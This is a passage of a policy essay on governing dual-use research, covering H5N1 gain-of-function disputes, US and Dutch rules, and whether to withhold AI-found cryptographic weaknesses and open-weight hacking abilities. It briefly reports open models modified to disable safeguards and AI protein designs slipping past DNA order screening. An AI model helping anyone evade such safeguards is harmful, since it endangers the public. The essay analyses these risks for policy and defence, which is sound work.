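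Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, calls the disclosure "messy and confusing". Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said whether the attacks broke them completely or only weakened them. Without these details, people online speculated, and some guessed that banks were days from disaster. Many also confused the discovery with separate papers in which Anthropic had openly described theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms.

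A reviewer with access could have answered the most pressing questions, which systems were at risk and how badly, without revealing any method. The CIRG has people who could do this. But sharing the details with its 21 members in several countries would make a leak more likely, and the US government might object to foreign members seeing them. A few members could review the work for the rest, as long as the companies did not pick them.

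### Disclose, delay or keep looking

Schneier thinks the companies should publish. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that disclosing weaknesses improves security and that vague warnings do not help, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the newspaper's report. He also expected other researchers to reproduce the findings soon with unrestricted AI models, and thought some might already have done so. If he is right, secrecy mainly hinders the independent experts who could work out what needs fixing.

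Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who used to work at Apple and Cloudflare, favored a delay. He accepted that others might be able to reproduce the work with existing AI, but thought that withholding the details would give defenders time and reduce the harm. A delay has a purpose here that it lacked for H5N1, because a replacement for the weak cryptography already exists and organisations need time to install it. But his argument supports only a temporary silence. Unlike the discoverers of the supposed new botulinum toxin, the companies have not said when they will publish or what would have to happen first.

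Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on cryptography, addressed the separate question of whether to slow the research. The companies paraphrase her as saying that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They cite her in defense of testing their models' ability to break codes, and add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is a good argument against banning such research, but it does not support withholding the results. The more likely adversaries are to find the same weaknesses, the less time secrecy gives defenders. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Chen's reported instruction, unless OpenAI meant to confine the work to a small, secure team.

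Schneier and Sullivan disagree mainly about whether the secret will last long enough for the vulnerable systems to be replaced. The companies have some evidence about how long it will last. They made their discoveries separately, but have not revealed whether they found the same weakness or used similar methods. If they did, a third group could probably do the same. An independent reviewer who had read both companies' work could report whether the discoveries overlap without putting anyone at risk.

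## The view that governments should set binding rules before the research begins

People who favor binding rules want review to start before the research does, when a government can still ask for a safer method, change the experiment or refuse to allow it. Once there is a result, officials can only try to control who learns of it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their cryptographic discoveries when they consulted the US government about what to disclose, and the H5N1 viruses already existed when the NSABB received the manuscripts.

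They also argue that only law binds everyone. Voluntary restraint fails if one laboratory opts out, and voluntary codes can be too general to settle a hard case. Fouchier sat on the advisory board for the Netherlands' 2007 code of conduct on biosecurity and used the code when he began his H5N1 project. In The Trench's 2015 interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen said that Fouchier was convinced his work complied. Van der Bruggen explained that the code was meant to make scientists think about risks, but that they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

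Governments do not always combine early review with binding law. The United States has reviewed experiments before they begin, but mainly by attaching conditions to grants, which do not bind scientists funded by other sources. The Netherlands applied a law backed by prison sentences to Fouchier's work, but only when his paper was ready to publish.

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate over H5N1 took the Dutch government by surprise, and officials saw an export licence as their only instrument, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). A 2009 EU regulation requires a licence to export listed items with both civil and military uses from the EU. The list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technical information needed to produce them, and sending that information by email counts as an export. According to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export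 Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European scientist had ever needed an export licence to submit a manuscript to a journal. If Fouchier had gone ahead without one, he could have faced six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

Fouchier applied under protest. The Dutch government held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts. It then granted the licence on 27 April 2012, a week after US officials had accepted the NSABB's advice to publish. It told parliament that it had carefully weighed every aspect, but Enemark found it unclear exactly how the government had reached its decision.

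Erasmus Medical Center, Fouchier's employer, went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both. It found that his study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign that it was new. The court also held that making H5N1 airborne was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic. It reasoned that if they could, states could not meet their duty under a UN Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

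The ruling exposed a tension between Fouchier's argument that the methods were too well known to need protecting and his argument that other scientists urgently needed the paper. Van der Bruggen noticed a similar problem with the other exemption. Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licence dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu.

Fouchier had better arguments about how the rule would work in practice. He told CIDRAP, in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, that hundreds of papers a year would need permits if every EU country applied the regulation this way. The regulation also did not list H7N9, a bird flu virus that had killed 43 people in China that year.

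In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the lower court's ruling without deciding whether the regulation applied. Erasmus had already received its licence, so the judges held that it had nothing left to sue over and that the lower court should never have heard the case. According to The Trench, the Dutch government thought the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen thought scientists would still have to apply, but the legal basis remained unclear. A scientist who wanted a court to decide whether the regulation applied would have to sue before asking for a licence.

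Export law is poorly suited to deciding who should read a paper, because it depends on whether information crosses a border. Van der Bruggen noted that a Dutch scientist who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although people abroad could read the article online within minutes.

Export controls also made restricted access harder. Most American research intended for publication needs no export licence, according to Orr's *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations*, but the H5N1 papers lost that exemption while publication was on hold. WGBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that the NSABB needed special American and Dutch licences to let foreign experts at its March meeting read the new manuscripts. The experts saw only paper copies, which they had to give back. Orr, a biologist at the US Commerce Department, therefore advised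 scientists to consider before starting whether their work might become unpublishable.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences later recommended that the Dutch government add earlier and more expert review through a small permanent board that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. Van der Bruggen, who had worked at the academy, said the government rejected the idea in October 2014 on the grounds that its export and biosecurity offices already had enough expertise. He objected that both offices belonged to the government and that dual-use research raised questions beyond exports.

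### American rules from 2012 to 2025

When the H5N1 dispute began, the United States had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic virus. Epstein traces the rules the country has adopted since, nearly all of which worked by withholding federal money. The table also includes the executive order that followed.

| Step | What triggered review | Who decided | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
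| March 2012: dual-use policy | Unclassified work with any of 15 pathogens and toxins, if scientists could reasonably anticipate one of seven worrying effects | The funding agency | Refusal of the grant |
| February 2013: H5N1 framework | Work likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | HHS, at a level above the funding agency | Refusal of the grant |
| September 2014: institutional policy | The same pathogens and effects as in 2012 | A review committee at the institution, working with the funding agency | Loss of federal funding |
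| October 2014: funding pause | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | The White House; agency heads could make urgent exceptions | No funding during the pause |
| 2017: framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Work likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | HHS, at a level above the funding agency | Refusal of the grant |
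| May 2024: combined policy | A wider range of dual-use work and enhanced pathogens, including those that cause moderate disease | Institutions and funding agencies, with department-level review of the most dangerous work | Refusal of the grant |
| May 2025: Executive Order 14292 | Work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agencies | Suspension or termination |

The 2012 policy would have covered both H5N1 studies, because the virus was on its list and greater transmissibility was one of its seven effects. But it held research that could start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller risks. The stricter 2013 framework required scientists to show, among other things, that the virus could arise in nature and that no safer method could answer the question.

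Epstein considers the condition about nature the most important, and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise on its own does little to protect anyone, but the virus could still cause a pandemic if it escaped from the laboratory. The condition is also easier to apply than a comparison of uncertain benefits and risks, because reviewers can reject a project without estimating either.

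The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents. Federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None of these accidents involved a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories could do such work safely. The government stopped funding the research until it had a new policy. HHS lifted its part of the pause in December 2017.

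By then the government had adopted a better trigger for review, which the NSABB had recommended. The 2017 framework applied to any pathogen that an experiment might make sufficiently dangerous, so scientists could no longer avoid review by starting with an unlisted or harmless-looking virus. A law passed in December 2022 also gave the White House science office the authority to make rules for every funding agency, whereas in 2017 it could only recommend them.

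The 2024 policy nevertheless dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, so scientists could argue that unspecified future knowledge justified creating a virus that would never arise naturally. Epstein found the change difficult to explain and warned that observers might suspect an agency had wanted the condition out of the way. Governments, like companies, invite this suspicion when they change a safety rule without giving a reason.

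The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Universities had already prepared plans and procedures for the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, NIH paused research that it or its grantees had identified as potentially dangerous.

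### The policy of July 2026

The new policy bans federal funding for a category of research outright, which no earlier policy had done. The United States Government defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work with a biological agent that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
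- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

These resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but they apply to any microorganism or toxin that can cause harm, not only the 15 listed in that policy. "Societal consequences" include damage to agriculture and the economy as well as human disease, so the ban could cover research on a crop disease.

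A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund it only after an outside check confirms that it does not belong in the banned category. The lead scientist must first attest in writing to how the project should be classified. If it might be dangerous, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks the classification again.

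The independent third-party review body, a single body serving the whole government, then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report, and it may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists declared their work safe. These are improvements on the NSABB, whose meetings NIH organised while also funding the research. But the funding agencies set up the new body, government officials may sit on it, and it only makes recommendations. Its independence will depend a great deal on who appoints its members, which the policy does not specify.

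Scientists must keep checking after the work begins, because they must stop and report within 24 hours whenever an experiment may have crossed into the banned category. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. Grant agreements must make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, so a false attestation could lead to a fraud case.

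The penalties give scientists a strong reason to report early. They also give universities a reason to avoid borderline research altogether, since the whole institution could lose its funding over one misjudgement.

The policy is much less strict with journals. They "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" reviewing potentially dangerous papers more strictly than usual, but neither is required. The policy also addresses publication before a paper exists. A project's risk-reduction plan can require the authors to warn a journal before they submit, and can restrict how they share information. The definition of societal consequences also includes "an information hazard", so reviewers could count the danger of the knowledge itself as a reason to stop an experiment.

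The instruction that institutions "will avoid" releasing information that compromises national security is hard to reconcile with Directive 189, under which the government may restrict unclassified research only if a statute allows it. The 2022 law directs the government to make information about this research more public without compromising national security, but that does not clearly give officials power over a scientific paper.

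NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept potentially dangerous projects on hold until the agency had its own requirements in place. The government had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance, so the suspension that began in 2025 would last well into autumn 2026 even if officials met every deadline.

### Whether institutions complied

HHS reviewed only four projects in the seven years after it adopted the 2017 framework. It approved two after changes, funded the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein writes that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

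The closest thing to a study of compliance is a spring 2024 survey of American biosafety and biosecurity staff, reported in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024). Of the 361 people who answered a question about enhanced pandemic pathogens, 63 (17%) said their workplace did research that might generate them, and another 44 did not know. Several respondents may have worked at the same place, but Epstein still estimates from the answers that dozens of institutions do such research.

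Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research never reached HHS. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Nobody inspected the projects, so the survey cannot settle which is right, but it found that some of the people responsible for safety did not know whether the rules applied to their own workplace.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, helps to explain the confusion. It found that the 2017 framework gave agencies no standard for deciding when an outcome was "reasonably anticipated". Agencies could therefore interpret the rule differently, and HHS could not be sure that it was seeing every project it should. GAO recommended that HHS set a standard and explain who carried out the reviews and how they applied the criteria. Both recommendations were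 still open in March 2025. A later GAO report found that HHS did not routinely publish key details about risks and how it reduced them, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*.

This is weak evidence about whether early review prevents dangerous research. None of the four projects went ahead as proposed, so the rules had some effect on the research HHS saw, but nobody knows how much research it did not see.

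### Vague definitions and fixed lists

Some scientists object that no one can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment must rely on a forecast. The 2024 policy counted an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are possible but very unlikely. Van der Bruggen says Fouchier's team was surprised when its virus became airborne. But the team had set out to learn whether this could happen, so a reviewer could have seen the danger without predicting the result.

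The 2026 policy reuses the 2024 definition for research that has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome. It does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research agencies may fund from research they may not. According to a footnote, the benefits of developing medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit would exempt a project from the ban, which otherwise allows no exceptions, or whether the footnote has no effect.

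This kind of ambiguity has already caused a public quarrel. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. Epstein traces this part of the dispute to their differing definitions of the term. Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant research that required special review under the 2017 framework.

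A list of pathogens is much clearer than a definition based on what a pathogen can do, but it goes out of date, as the omission of H7N9 from the EU's list shows. The definition covers new threats but leads to more arguments about what it means. Choosing between them is harder when the government wants a rule to bind everyone. A funding agency can refuse a grant on a fairly loose judgement, but Epstein warns that a court might strike down a law that did not make clear to scientists what it prohibited. Rules that bind everyone therefore need the clearest definitions, and nobody has yet written one for this research that is both clear and broad.

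### Frequent changes

The United States has adopted eight sets of rules in 14 years, counting the 2014 pause and the 2025 order. Some changes corrected earlier mistakes, but others halted research for months or years while officials wrote the replacement. A university that had trained its staff for the 2024 policy had to retrain them for the 2026 one, and an early-career scientist whose project stopped in 2025 may not be able to wait for it to resume.

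A statute would be harder to reverse, but its mistakes would also be harder to correct. Epstein suggests that Congress set the basic obligation and leave the technical details to an agency, which can update them as the science changes. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years. A predictable review is a good way to change a rule if officials explain what they learned from the last version and give institutions time to adjust.

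### Private money and other countries

Grant conditions cannot stop a company or a foundation from paying for an experiment. Congress could have applied the 2022 law to all research on enhanced pathogens, but limited it to federally funded work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Risky Research Review Act would create a new security board in the executive branch, but it too would review only federal funding.

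The 2026 policy narrows this gap slightly. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report any dangerous work that others pay for, although they do not have to stop it. The government only encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar procedures. It warns that refusing may make it harder to get grants later, but this will matter little to companies that never want one.

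Congress might not need an entirely new law. Epstein points out that the government already regulates the possession and use of certain dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research. Officials might be able to add enhanced pandemic pathogens to those regulations and require approval before anyone makes them. This would come closest to combining early review with rules that bind everyone in the country, if courts upheld the definition of these pathogens.

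A national rule would still not bind other countries. The new U.S. policy bars federal money from research in "countries of concern" and restricts it in countries with weak oversight, but the governments of those countries can pay for the same experiments. If American restrictions drive a project to a less careful laboratory, they could make an accident more likely. The loss of American money and expertise might instead prevent the project from happening. The evidence from the H5N1 dispute is mixed. Researchers around the world observed the voluntary pause, but Fouchier planned to resume work that NIH did not fund without waiting for the United States to finish its rules.

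International law offers only partial help. Enemark notes that the Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries from helping anyone acquire such weapons, but also requires them to share biological knowledge as fully as possible for peaceful purposes. The UN Security Council requires every state to control exports of related materials. Neither sets a common rule on which peaceful experiments are too dangerous.

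Some infectious disease and biosafety experts worry that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the United States less prepared for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). This is a serious loss if the research would have helped, but GAO found that experts disagree on whether such work has contributed directly to vaccines or treatments. The case for a ban is strongest when the danger is great and the expected benefit is speculative. The abandoned "No Blue Sky" principle was meant to identify roughly this kind of research.

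### Political control

A government that can stop dangerous research can also cite safety to stop research it dislikes. Between March and June 2025, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, and federal judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. Not all of the cuts involved dangerous research, but they show how much damage an agency can do before a court intervenes.

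The 2026 policy gives political officials a good deal of influence. The president's executive office must approve every agency's plan for carrying it out. Officials decide which foreign institutions are "of concern" and can ask for faster review of projects they consider critical to national security. The policy sets out no way for scientists to appeal the review body's recommendation against them. The body does have to publish its members' names and report on its recommendations, which would make it easier to notice if it favored some institutions or treated similar projects differently. But it can leave out information about national security or commercial secrets, and the funding agency still makes the final decision.

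None of this makes binding rules a mistake, since companies and universities can also misuse the power to decide, and a government at least has to answer to courts and voters. But a rule needs precise terms, published reasons and some form of appeal, because a vague definition gives a dishonest official nearly as much freedom as no rule at all.

### AI and research on a computer

The July policy treats AI in biology differently from laboratory work. It exempts purely computational research from the ban, even research to design new forms of a biological agent, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent. Yet the administration's own AI Action Plan had warned in July 2025 that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens, as Nextgov notes.

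The exemption has a reasonable basis, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a ban on biological modelling would stop a great deal of harmless and useful work. It leaves the government relying on a later review of the physical experiment. That would be enough if everyone capable of carrying out the experiment had to go through the review, but people without a federal grant do not, and a developer can publish a design or a model's weights for anyone to use. Many potential users would therefore never face the review.

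Epstein saw a related gap in the 2024 policy, which covered changes to existing pathogens and the recreation of extinct ones, but not new pathogens designed from scratch. AI tools might eventually make such designs possible. The broader 2026 definition includes engineered and synthetic agents. It closes the gap for federally funded scientists who want to build such a pathogen, but not for those who develop the software that could design it.

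Grant conditions would be even less useful for binding large AI developers, which can pay for their own research. A government would need a statute or an existing power that does not depend on funding. The Dutch case shows the risk of stretching an existing power to cover a new situation. Export law let officials act quickly on Fouchier's paper, but three years of litigation did not establish whether they had the right to use it.

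It is also harder to decide when AI research "begins". Fouchier's team asked a specific question about a specific virus, so a reviewer could have judged the proposal. An AI developer may train a model for general use and learn only during development that it has or might have a dangerous ability. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking skills in an unfinished model. A single review before training would probably miss this. The biology policy's requirement to stop and report an unexpected hazard within 24 hours is more relevant. A law that applied it to AI would have to specify which test results count as a hazard and who can allow the work to resume.

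## Whether withholding or restricting results reduces the danger

The four views differ first on whether withholding a hazardous result makes misuse less likely. Anyone who expects attackers to get the result anyway has little reason to want a review board or a law that could suppress it. Kawaoka doubted that redaction would stop a determined attacker, and Schneier expects others to reproduce the secret cryptographic findings soon. The six NSABB dissenters, however, thought that keeping Fouchier's data out of print would make misuse less likely, at least in the near term. All of them could be right, because secrecy works better for some results than for others.

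### How publication helps both sides

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for distinguishing cases where withholding results reduces the danger from cases where it does not. They wrote the paper after the GPT-2 dispute, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. Security researchers often argue that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that publicizing it gets it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe largely accept this argument for software but doubt that it holds for AI.

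A publication can help attackers cause harm and help defenders prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by working it out or learning it from each other. It also depends on whether they can use what they read, which may take money, equipment and skills that a paper doesn't supply. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

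Different parts of a project help different people. A new scientific insight matters most to skilled researchers who would otherwise have narrowly missed it, while code helps people who could not have written it themselves. A model's weights help those who cannot afford to train one. An institution worried about a particular kind of attacker can withhold the parts that would help that attacker most.

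For defenders, the value of a publication depends on how many more people will work on a solution because of it, whether a solution exists, and how easily the solution can be distributed. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. But some viruses are very hard to make vaccines for, and HIV still has none. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace those systems building by building.

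Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. But in 2020 they were thinking mainly of fake text and speech. Much of the concern in 2026 is about hacking, and Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism applies less there because defenders can repair the software under attack.

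The framework covers only deliberate misuse and its prevention. A result could make the world slightly less secure and still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a laboratory discovers a weakness. Defenders need 12 months to prepare a defence, and attackers would need four months to find the weakness themselves. The danger lasts from the day attackers learn of the weakness until the defence is ready.

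| Choice | Attackers have it | Defence is ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Now | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Withhold, and defenders work just as fast | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Withhold, and secrecy slows the defence | Month 4 | Month 17 | 13 months |

Secrecy can slow a defence because fewer people know to work on it, or because those who do know lack the details. If a defence would take *D* months after publication, publishing leaves *D* months of exposure. If secrecy delays the defence by *s* months and attackers need *R* months to rediscover the result, withholding leaves *D* + *s* − *R* months of exposure, or none if the defence is ready first. Withholding therefore shortens the exposure whenever *s* is smaller than *R*. If rediscovery takes four months, withholding helps when secrecy delays the defence by less than four months and hurts when the delay is longer.

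The calculation is too simple because it treats every month of exposure as equally dangerous. Publication gives a result to everyone at once, whereas rediscovery may give it to a single group, so 13 months of exposure after rediscovery could be safer than 12 months after publication. If no defence will ever exist, withholding only postpones the danger by four months.

### How soon others catch up

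Other experts can reproduce a hazardous result quickly. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both made airborne H5N1 in time to submit papers in 2011, and two students copied GPT-2 within six months of its announcement. Withholding a result can still reduce the danger, because most attackers are less capable than the leading laboratories. Rediscovery by another expert matters mainly if that expert then publishes.

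Researchers have measured how long it takes the first open AI model to match a closed one. Releasing a model's weights gives its abilities to everyone, including attackers, so this lag is roughly how long a closed developer can keep an ability out of uncontrolled use.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations of this kind, and none of them included active defenders. AISI also made no special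 effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to hacking. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the best open model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

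| Estimate | Ability | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for open models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

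According to the latest of these estimates, open models are three to four and a half months behind overall and probably further behind in hacking. AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025, but Barry's estimate of the gap for a newer GLM model is no smaller than AISI's, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

The gap can also be much larger in the most dangerous skills than it is on average. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of them into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, while the leading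 closed models did so with an average of 20. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

These lags start when the public can first use a closed model. As Raschka notes, developers may have had the same ability in private for some time before that. A developer that immediately shares a discovery with defenders could therefore give them more time than the lag suggests. But a closed developer acting alone cannot control how soon open models catch up. The best open model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was Chinese. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an American ban on open weights would not have kept the strongest open model from anyone.

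### What instructions cannot teach

Attackers need time to turn knowledge into action, and some never succeed. In biology, much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it more by watching and practising than by reading.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with complex tasks in a physical laboratory. The paper reports that access to the models did not help participants complete the main sequence of tasks. Few people in either group completed it, so the trial could have missed a real difference. The novices with LLMs did find it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what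 a healthy cell culture looks like.

This result is reassuring about complete beginners using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and it doesn't cover a trained biologist in the Goldilocks zone, who already has the manual skills and lacks one piece of knowledge. The NSABB was more worried about people like that, and about governments, than about amateurs.

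The need for skill is a weaker barrier in hacking, because the model can do the work itself. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack without a human expert directing each step. A person who downloads such a model still needs a target and a way into its network, but does not need years of training.

### The marginal risk of open weights

Releasing an open model may add little danger if others of similar ability are already available. OpenAI tried to measure this marginal risk before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, to see how capable a malicious user might make it. It then compared this version with existing models, including three Chinese open ones, on four tests designed by an outside organisation, SecureBio.

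*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the release seems to have added little risk in this area. But the total risk may still be large, since a release can add little risk because somebody else has already released something dangerous. The best models also came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. However, written tests may overstate the practical danger, given how little the models of that period helped novices in the laboratory.

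Comparing each release only with the one before can hide a gradual increase in what is freely available. Ten developers could each add a little, and together add a great deal that none of them would have released in one step. Shevlane and Dafoe want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would not let researchers excuse a publication because others have published something similar or soon will.

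This is a good test for a general release norm, but it is too strict for a single release when equivalent weights are already online, because withholding another copy protects nobody. Expecting a rival to publish soon is a much worse reason to release, because the expectation may be wrong and developers who act on it help make it true.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the checks on an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. One that would surpass them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them would need only simple checks. This is sensible, but it depends on comparing each new model with what people can already use, which most evaluations still did not do systematically in November 2026.

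A comparison of open and closed models should also include price and supervision. AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model that only matches an older closed one can therefore add risk, because an attacker can run it cheaply without a provider that could monitor their use or suspend their account.

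Developers of open models have few ways to reduce that risk. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had modified many open models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data looked more promising than adding safeguards later, but the available techniques were still immature.

### Why the 2012 channel failed

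Restricted access is meant to provide the benefit of secrecy without slowing the defence. In the illustration, it should keep attackers waiting until month 4 while defenders finish in month 12. The American government promised such an arrangement for the H5N1 details in December 2011 but had not produced one by March 2012.

About five years before the H5N1 papers, John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues studied a similar scenario. They realised that the government would need a system for sharing such results, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The government still had no such system when the papers arrived, and it had to create one while two journals waited.

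Export controls made it unusually hard to share the details only with trusted people. Alice Gast, who had co-chaired an expert panel on the subject, told the American radio network NPR, in a report that WGBH republished, that basic research is exempt from these controls only while scientists share its results openly. Restricting the details to trusted people therefore made it illegal to send the details abroad without a licence, and Fouchier's list of recipients covered many countries.

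Licences could be obtained, since the NSABB had got them for its March meeting. Foreign experts borrowed paper copies there, but these would be useless to a laboratory that had to compare new virus samples with the mutations every week. A working channel also needed an agency to vet applicants and take responsibility for any leak, and Berns said none would take the job. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, understood from officials in March that "various legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing with some people and not others, which left him and his colleagues to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

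It is hard to say how much redaction without a channel would have slowed the defence. The delay could have been indefinite if the mutation data were essential for surveillance, but defenders would not have lost much if the data had little immediate use, as the NSABB's minority suspected. Both the minority and the majority wanted the government to build a channel for the next case, and the board expected results that needed one "in the very near future".

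### Screening DNA orders

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used restricted access successfully, under easier conditions, for their October 2025 *Science* paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. The researchers tested whether AI protein design tools could defeat those checks, and thousands of altered sequences got through.

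The Microsoft-led researchers told the screening companies before they told the public, and worked with the companies on a fix. In a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The altered sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would produce a working protein.

*Science* then published the finding, which gave readers the warning. A separate non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), keeps the sensitive data and releases them to applicants it has vetted. People who build screening software can apply for access.

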